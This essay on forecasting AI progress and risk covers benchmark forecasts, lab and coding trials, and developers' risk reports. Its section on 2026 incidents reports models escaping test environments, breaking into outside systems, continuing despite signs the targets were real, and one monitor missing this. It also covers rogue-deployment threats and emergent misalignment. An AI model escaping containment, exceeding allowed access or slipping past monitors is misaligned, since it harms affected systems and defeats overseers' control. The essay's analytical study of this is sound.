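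The other early result concerns time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. METR had therefore reported about 84% of the expected increase within three weeks of the survey opening. The median forecast will be too low if any model beats the Mythos figure by more than 18 minutes before the year ends.

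Superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did in 2022, but they no longer do so consistently. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

In a wider comparison from October 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less so. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Todd counts his own forecasts among those that were too low. However, the forecasts are one writer's selection, and company leaders' public statements are often too vague to score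 as strictly as a tournament question.

Skill at forecasting doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, said that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen said it would take one or two years. By July 2026 an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on the institute's changing set of questions, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Cowen's forecast looks much better so far, but one pair of forecasts is weak evidence of who is generally more reliable.

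### What a handful of questions can show

We can learn almost nothing about calibration from a single 30% forecast for an event that then happened, such as the rise in OpenAI's chemical and biological risk level. The survey's three forecasts together are also compatible with good calibration. If the true chances were 60%, 65% and 30%, and the events were independent, all three would happen about 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3). If one event made the others more likely, the figure would be higher.

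The benchmark medians don't show whether the experts were well calibrated either. The true score was above the median on four of the five tests, but five coin flips give at least four heads about 19% of the time. The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. For a respondent whose median for Cybench was 62%, a result of 82% would be unremarkable if her 90% range was 40% to 90%, but a serious failure if it was 57% to 67%.

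If the percentages in the table are the chances of progress at least that fast, the tournament's four outcomes fell at about the 79th, 75th, 57th and 91st percentiles of the experts' forecasts. A calibrated forecaster's outcomes would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. The experts underestimated progress on all four questions, but a 90% range from the 5th to the 95th percentile would have contained every outcome, so these answers don't show that their ranges were too narrow. For the superforecasters, the outcomes fell at about the 91st, 93rd, 80th and 98th percentiles, which is harder to attribute to bad luck.

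These forecasts could be strong evidence of miscalibration or hardly any, depending on whether the four questions were independent. The experts' four probabilities add up to 0.985, and the superforecasters' add up to 0.389. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 4% chance (0.985⁴ ÷ 24) of a total as low as the experts' and about a 0.1% chance of one as low as the superforecasters'. If a single cause determined all four results, so that they always fell at the same percentile, those chances would be about 25% and 10%.

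Even dozens of questions may be too few to show whether forecasters are well calibrated. In an older review of its own record, Metaculus found that its crowd had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50% (lower is better). Critics had called the crowd's performance close to chance, based on a smaller set of questions on which it scored 0.237. Metaculus then simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts, and this crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus could therefore neither rule out nor demonstrate perfect calibration. Many of the questions were about laws, politics or company finances, and most of the forecasters were not AI experts, so this is only indirect evidence about experts' judgement of capabilities.

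### One surprise or several?

Scores on the benchmarks in the 2022 tournament had causes in common, such as spending on training. A company that spends more can train a larger model on more data, which tends to raise scores on mathematics, exams and reading at once. Superforecasters expected this spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts expected 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Over two years, spending would multiply by about 1.4 at the experts' highest rate and by about 3.7 at Epoch AI's. Both groups also expected slower improvements in algorithms than Epoch AI did.

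One mistake about spending could therefore have made a forecaster's answers to all four AI questions too low. Calleo found this problem of correlated test questions in expert studies.

A single surprise is a less convincing explanation for the whole record. Hypermind's forecasters forecast too little progress in 2021, as did the tournament's participants in 2022 and, it seems, the panel's experts in late 2025. Later forecasters could have learned from the earlier misses. One tournament participant even cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress, yet both groups still underestimated it.

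Other forecasts from the same years were not consistently low. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were about right for 2023, and the AI Digest respondents were close on several benchmarks for 2025. These forecasters may have done better because they specialised in AI or chose to answer questions about it, or because they were looking only about a year ahead. The evidence suggests that forecasters often guess low, most clearly among generalists and over longer periods, but it doesn't show how strong this tendency is among AI experts.

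Repeated forecasts from the same people would show whether experts' errors come from a lasting bias or bad luck. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. If one unexpected advance caused the errors, experts should miss in the same direction that year and then become more accurate. If they are persistently too cautious, their forecasts should be too low in most years, including on questions that don't depend on the same advance.

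## How well do experts judge AI's effects in fields such as biology and software?

Experts have mostly judged these effects badly in the few cases where researchers have measured them. In two randomised trials in 2025, one with beginners in a biology laboratory and one with experienced programmers, most forecasters expected AI to help much more than it did. But AI matched top virologists on a test years earlier than biologists and biosecurity experts had expected. Two trials are too few to establish that experts underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical effects, and AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, which does not fit that pattern.

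To predict how much AI will help a beginner in a laboratory, an expert needs to know what the AI system can do, how beginners manage without it, and how well they can use its advice. AI researchers usually know the most about the system, and virologists know the most about the laboratory work, but few people in either group have watched untrained beginners attempt that work alone.

### A virology test that AI passed years early

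In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about 13 capabilities that AI might acquire. One was to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix practical problems in experiments. The median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. But when the researchers checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best team in April 2025.

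Individual virologists did worse than the teams. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, notes one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial described below, writing for METR (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, a newer model, got 52% of the questions without images right, compared with a human-expert reference score of 21.1%.

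The forecast was off by about five years or more, but it covered only one event, and a median date doesn't show how likely people thought an earlier result was.

A lack of knowledge about biology probably doesn't explain the error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. But the date when AI will pass a virology test depends mainly on the pace of AI progress, which was outside most of these experts' field. AI specialists also tended to underestimate AI's benchmark results, though, so the biosecurity experts' lack of AI expertise may not have been the main problem.

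The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus.

So a good test result raised the experts' estimates at least as much as a widespread practical ability did. The estimates may be consistent, because an AI system with such knowledge could help attackers in other ways, and the two medians may come from different people. But the pattern suggests that many experts took the test as a strong sign of practical help. The laboratory trial could check that assumption.

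### Beginners in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had eight weeks to work through basic laboratory tasks related to virus research, with equipment and materials but no protocols and no help from other people. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and leading AI models. These models did not have the safety classifiers that normally block some dangerous requests.

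The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%).

The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large benefit from AI than against a modest one. A rough 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Because success was so rare, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real increase from 6.6% to about 12%.

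Other results suggest that AI helped a little. On one core task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, although chance could explain the gap. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, chosen after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

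Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### What the virologists got wrong

Before the trial's results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the success rate in each group. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most respondents were too optimistic about both groups, and that virologists were the furthest off. The table also includes the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

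| Source of the figures | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Planning assumptions | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The virologists' median forecast was 24 percentage points higher than the superforecasters' for people with AI, and 22 points higher for people without it. Both groups expected AI to add a similar amount, so most of the virologists' extra error came from misjudging how well beginners do laboratory work, a subject close to their own field.

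The superforecasters accurately predicted how people without AI would do. They forecast a success rate of 8%, or about six of the 76 people, and five succeeded. But they overestimated how much AI would help. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as they forecast, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes only about 0.4% of the time.

The virologists were no worse than the superforecasters at judging AI's relative benefit, and possibly better. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. Hong and colleagues' model gives an increase of about a third for all three core tasks, with a range from a 31% decrease to a 135% increase.

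The difference between two medians can also mislead, because it isn't necessarily the median of the individual differences. Suppose three people forecast 5%, 10% and 30% without AI, and 30%, 12% and 31% with it. They expect gains of 25, 2 and 1 points, so the median gain is 2 points. But the median forecast rises from 10% to 30%, and reading that 20-point difference as the gain a typical person expected would be a large overestimate.

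The biosecurity experts may have expected more help from AI than the virologists and superforecasters did. The medians for all 77 respondents were 15 points apart, a wider gap than for either virologists or superforecasters, and the medians for all 47 domain experts were 20% and 40%. The individual forecasts would be needed to confirm that the biosecurity experts differed.

The differences between groups could also be due to chance. When Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.065 for people with AI and 0.179 for people without it. When they compared superforecasters with all the domain experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727, respectively. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

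Parry and colleagues also repeatedly drew random samples from their respondents. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. They call this order robust, but it seems fairly uncertain, since it could be absent from almost a quarter of the samples.

The evidence that the virologists did badly is stronger. Parry and colleagues scored everyone's forecasts on 12 questions about the trial and identified the 15 most accurate people. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If the groups had been equally skilled, there would have been only about a 1.5% chance of all 17 virologists missing the top 15. However, because all the questions were about the same trial, a single mistaken belief about beginners could have made many of a virologist's forecasts inaccurate.

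The virologists may have misjudged beginners because they mostly see students who can ask a supervisor for help when they make a mistake, which the trial's participants couldn't do. If so, their experience applied to a different question from the one in the survey, as with the weather forecasters who knew how often it rained at one gauge but not how often it rained anywhere in the city.

Even the trial's designers were too optimistic about how well beginners would do, although they had consulted experts and run a pilot. But beginners without AI did much better than the designers expected at growing cells, which had seemed likely to require a teacher.

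Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that domain experts offer the most valid judgements of how an AI capability turns into risk. The virologists' forecasts suggest that the relevant domain may be narrower than "virology". One trial does not show that superforecasters are generally better at such questions, since the Forecasting Research Institute found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate in the 2022 tournament.

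The trial changed people's estimates of catastrophic risk less than it changed their opinions of AI as a laboratory assistant. Of the 65 respondents who completed a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The median estimate for all 77 respondents in the first survey was 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the 2025 study, although AI had since matched the top virology team. The median expert in the 2025 study had said that such a result would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys had different samples and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, experts may find a test result more alarming when they imagine it than after it happens.

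The respondents also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. This raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%, a much smaller increase than the test result had produced in the earlier study. A fivefold increase in success in a real laboratory should be at least as worrying as a high score on a test.

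### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

For METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing errors and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks for which the developers could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer than they would have without AI.

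| Group | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers, looking back afterwards | 20% shorter |
| 34 economists | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |

The machine-learning experts expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 62 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate was 119 minutes. That estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 102 to 139 minutes, but all of the groups' forecasts were far outside that range.

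The developers, who knew the projects best, made the closest estimates, though they were still wrong about whether AI would help at all. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, the people with the most relevant technical knowledge did worst. The economists and machine-learning experts knew the study's design and received money for accuracy, but the payment was not very sensitive to mistakes. Someone whose estimate of the ratio between the two times was off by 0.5 would still have received three-quarters of the maximum.

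Earlier research may have misled the experts. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster on artificial tasks, and the experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% fall about midway between those results. But those tasks required little knowledge of a particular project, while the developers in METR's trial worked on code they knew very well. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

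The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. This is closer to discrimination than to calibration, although Becker and colleagues describe it as good calibration about the relative length of tasks. The developers could tell a long task from a short one and still be wrong about AI's effect on both.

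More surprisingly, they still believed after finishing the tasks that AI had made them faster. One explanation is that, although they had plenty of experience with AI, they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, and the effect of AI has probably changed since. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced completion times by an estimated 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the original developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new ones, so a small slowdown is possible in both groups.

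METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks for the same reason. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

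The original forecasts were still wrong, because they were about the earlier tools. But these results show that findings like the first trial's can quickly become outdated. An expert who learned from that trial that AI slows programmers down might have been wrong by the end of the same year.

Estimates based on the amount of code written, rather than the time tasks take, can be much higher. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, although others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line was as good and as concise as before, but people can write more code without achieving more. In the 2025 trial, developers produced 47% more lines per hour of forecast work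 when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish.

### Do experts underestimate test scores and overestimate practical effects?

The evidence from biology and software fits this pattern. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and on many of the other benchmarks, but overestimated its effect in both trials.

The gap may exist because biology benchmarks leave out difficulties that beginners face. Experts write the questions in precise technical terms, and the AI system only has to answer them correctly. A beginner has to work out what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice by hand. In one part of the laboratory trial, AI models frequently recommended the wrong materials, and many participants probably didn't know enough to notice. A forecaster impressed by the test scores could easily underestimate these difficulties.

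But the questions about tests were mostly about future AI systems, while the questions about the trials concerned existing ones. People who expect AI to improve slowly but overrate current systems would underestimate the test scores and overestimate the effects in trials, even if they were equally good at judging both. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the same people to predict a future model's test score and its effect in a trial.

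Experts may also expect too much from any treatment tested in a trial, not just AI. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters, on average, overestimate the effects of treatments in social science. If the same tendency explains the forecasting errors in these two trials, those errors are weak evidence about how well experts understand AI.

AI revenue is a clear counterexample to the pattern. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was only about half the actual figure. Unlike a test score, revenue depends on whether people and companies find AI useful enough to pay for.

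However, people can pay for a tool that helps them less than they think. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down, so they might have paid for it. Revenue could therefore exceed forecasts even if experts overestimate AI's effect on people's work. Alternatively, AI may be very useful for other work, such as starting a new program or editing unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on such tasks.

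The trials may also underestimate what people can do with AI outside an experiment. The trial researcher writing for METR suggests that participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI. For example, 40% of the AI group in the laboratory never uploaded an image. But participants who uploaded images or used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers checked this. The METR piece also suggests that other people can take months to build useful tools around a new model.

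Experts have had few chances to learn from such trials. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies released four leading AI models in that time. People who forecast AI's practical effects, unlike those who forecast benchmark scores, may get only one clear result a year, for models that are already out of date.

Parry and colleagues asked people who had learned the 2025 result to forecast a repeat of the trial. The median respondent predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Those forecasts might be too low, since people who have just guessed too high can overcorrect. But a repeat of the same size may not show whether the forecasts are too low. In a group of 77 people, 7% is about five successes and 11% is eight or nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. To distinguish the two rates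 reliably, researchers would need about 800 people in each group.

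## Do AI developers judge the risks of their own systems well?

Most of the risk judgements that AI developers publish can't be scored for calibration, because they use words such as "very low" instead of probabilities. People can check the assumptions behind these judgements, though, and in 2026 several turned out to be false. This is evidence that developers overlooked weaknesses in their own safeguards, but it doesn't show that outsiders would have estimated the risks better.

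A proper comparison would need developers and outsiders to give probabilities for the same events before anyone knew the outcomes. For example, both could estimate the chance that a model under test will reach a computer system outside its test environment in the next six months. The AI Digest survey collected outsiders' probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk levels, but that question would be a poor one for a comparison because OpenAI decides the answer.

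Regulators don't clearly ask for such numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul AI summit commitments all recommend that developers assess large-scale risks, but largely let them choose how.

### What developers publish

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low, but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave nearly the same rating in February 2026. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, it called the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, also rated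 the alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

Anthropic says the risk rose but still labels it "very low", so a reader can't tell whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of the British government's National Risk Register, which places dangers in categories of likelihood and impact. If Anthropic defined "very low" as, say, 0.1% to 1% a year, outsiders could at least compare it with their own estimates.

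Developers also survey their staff. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 18 responses to an internal survey about Mythos Preview. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought there was a 50% chance it could do so after three months' work on its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its tasks.

Those four answers are probabilities with a deadline, but they are almost useless for measuring calibration. They all concern the same event, and a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the event happens. It is also unclear who would decide whether the model qualified. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so.

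Of the 18 people surveyed, 17 didn't think the model was a replacement for an entry-level researcher yet. Anthropic concluded that the survey was consistent with the model not being a replacement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this was the wrong question, because the answers were also consistent with the model being one. He has a point, but the 17 answers are still weak evidence for Anthropic's view.

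In another survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about four times as productive as they were without AI. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had less than doubled. Both estimates could be right, because extra work doesn't speed up research in proportion. METR had not measured the effect but suspected that the staff's estimates were too high, according to a statement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

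### Why a precautionary classification is not a probability

Some of the tests that developers use can suggest that a model lacks a dangerous ability but can't show that it has one. A model that fails a set of research tasks probably can't automate research, but one that passes may still lack important abilities that the tasks don't measure. Mythos Preview did so well on Anthropic's tasks that the company no longer counted them as evidence that the model was below its danger threshold.

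A developer may say that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, but this statement can be true at very different probabilities. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the capability. If every model with the capability passes a test for it, and half of those without it also pass, a pass raises the chance to only about 18%.

Whether to add safeguards also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add them whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Models with a 10% chance of being dangerous would all get safeguards, and nine in ten of them wouldn't need them. An analyst who treated each decision to add safeguards as a forecast that the model was certain to be dangerous would call this developer badly overconfident,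 although every decision was reasonable.

Anthropic took precautions of this kind with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. It judged that both models fell short of its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but still gave them broader safeguards than it gave weaker models. The safeguards therefore don't show how likely Anthropic thought it was that the two models had crossed the threshold.

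In August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". It said that the change reflected greater uncertainty after the incidents described below, and that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The incidents were new evidence about how far to trust those arguments, and an estimate of the risk should reflect them, although The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the change as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the arguments are sound and 5% if they are flawed, and there is a 10% chance that they are flawed. The overall risk is then about 0.6% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%), and most of it comes from the possibility that the arguments are flawed.

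### What the 2026 incidents tested

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, this happened during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was mainly responsible. The tests relied on the environment to contain the models.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), based on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, says the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that someone had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to such an incident. OpenAI's technical report sets out new measures for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

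A warning that came true may seem more impressive now than it was at the time. If people at a company give 50 warnings a year and one comes true, a typical warning has about a 2% chance of coming true. The escapes in earlier tests are stronger evidence against OpenAI's judgement than such a warning, because they had already shown that containment could fail.

Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and described them on 30 July. It later discovered that this search had missed some transcripts, including one with the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

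Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. When researchers reran parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

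Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. This is a clear case of a developer being too confident, even though it was interpreting a past event and had the full transcripts. However, the company published a correction within months.

Anthropic's earlier assessments had identified the type of problem but not how serious it could become. Its previous system cards had reported milder versions of both kinds of behaviour. Its pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

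Anthropic also used the incidents to check whether its monitoring would have worked. One kind of monitor would have missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic has tightened its monitoring since the incidents, so success on these cases is weaker evidence that it would catch the next unexpected one.

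### Allowing for hindsight

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't directly contradict Anthropic's "very low" rating, which was about the risk of contributing to one. A single incident also wouldn't show that a developer was wrong to consider incidents unlikely. If a perfectly calibrated developer relies on 200 safety assumptions and gives each a 98% chance of being true, about four will be false, and those are the ones journalists will write about.

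A small risk per test also adds up over many tests. If each test had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an incident, 141,000 independent tests would have about a 76% chance of causing at least one. Real tests aren't independent, because one configuration mistake can affect many of them. Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one containment failure than to four.

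Hindsight is less of a problem when an assumption was already false at the time of the assessment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's commentary on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in the filters that Anthropic used against biological and chemical misuse. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and afterwards raised its previous rating of the risk from known weapons. Although luck partly determined whether anyone misused the models in those months, Anthropic could have checked whether the filters were running.

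An outside assessment from before the July incidents seems more alarming than Anthropic's. METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without humans knowing.

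That was a useful warning, but it doesn't show that METR was better calibrated than the developers. "Plausibly" is no easier to score than "very low", and the two judgements were about different events. Agents could have the means to start a small rogue deployment and still be very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe.

### Can researchers predict alignment experiments?

Experiments on alignment could be a fairer test, because researchers can state probabilities beforehand and learn the result within weeks. One well-known finding is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

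An accidental discovery suggests that the researchers didn't expect the result, but not what probability they would have given it beforehand. Betley and colleagues also surveyed other researchers' expectations. A survey about one striking finding can show that it surprised people, but surprising findings attract more attention than others. To measure calibration, researchers would need to forecast the results of a series of planned experiments, including those that turn out to be dull.

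Experiments can also be hard to interpret. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. At first, a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. This was mostly an effect of the length of the answers in the training data, and after the researchers corrected for it, models could become misaligned again. A forecast of a quick cure would have seemed correct until that correction.

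Developers can't always explain their own models' behaviour, even afterwards. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning in its most serious incident. It found that such reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and suspects that changes in training were responsible. Developers who can't confidently explain why a behaviour appeared or declined will probably struggle to predict how the next model will behave.

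### An analogy from clinical trials

Medicine has a much larger record of people forecasting the results of their own projects. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the lead researchers of newly registered trials how likely it was that the treatment would have a statistically significant benefit on the trial's main measure, that the trial would recruit enough patients, and that it would close on time. This is only an analogy for AI developers, but the trial forecasts have dates and clear outcomes, which developers' risk ratings lack.

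| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The discrimination figure is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

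The researchers were too optimistic about all three events, but they had some ability to tell which treatments would succeed. Benjamin and colleagues put the calibration part of the Brier score for that question at 0.064. Correcting the researchers' probabilities without changing their order would therefore have improved their score from 0.25 to about 0.19.

They did worst on practical matters. The probabilities they gave for trials closing on time were far too high, and hardly better than guesses at telling punctual trials from late ones. Giving every trial the base rate for closing on time would have improved their score from 0.52 to 0.14. AI developers might have a similar weakness, since the failed containment and the missing filters were practical problems, but there are too few incidents to establish a pattern.

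The analogy with AI developers is limited, partly because the researchers forecast events that were much more common than AI catastrophes. Only 740 of the 4,443 researchers invited gave forecasts, and they received no reward for accuracy. Each made forecasts for just one trial, so the scores describe the group's calibration but not any individual's. Benjamin and colleagues compared the forecasts with simple rules but not with outside experts' forecasts, which might also have been too optimistic.

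### Inside knowledge and its limits

Developers know things about their models that outsiders can't easily learn. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their work before its release, and that experience was the main reason the company concluded the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Staff who use a model every day find out quickly when it makes mistakes, so they may become well calibrated about how it performs on their own tasks.

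METR also thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. But its assessment was only partly independent, because METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. If Anthropic's information was misleading, both assessments could have been wrong in the same way.

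Fast feedback also helps only if someone looks at it. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, before the company published its rating of "very low but not negligible" in February. The evidence was already in its transcripts, but nobody found it until months later. Outsiders missed it too, but most of them had no access to the transcripts.

Developers have a financial reason to judge their models safe enough to release, and people who have spent months building a model may not want to believe it is dangerous. Such attachment could explain the clinical researchers' optimism, though Benjamin and colleagues didn't test what caused it. But incentives don't explain everything developers publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) was initially sceptical of developers' risk reports but came to value them, provided Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst, because it had revealed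 alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose.

An investigation of Anthropic's incidents may show more of what insiders missed. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. METR could ask employees how likely they had thought such incidents were, but knowing what happened would affect their memories. Asking employees and outsiders the same questions about the next round of tests would produce forecasts that could be scored.

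## Can short-term accuracy show whose catastrophe estimates to trust?

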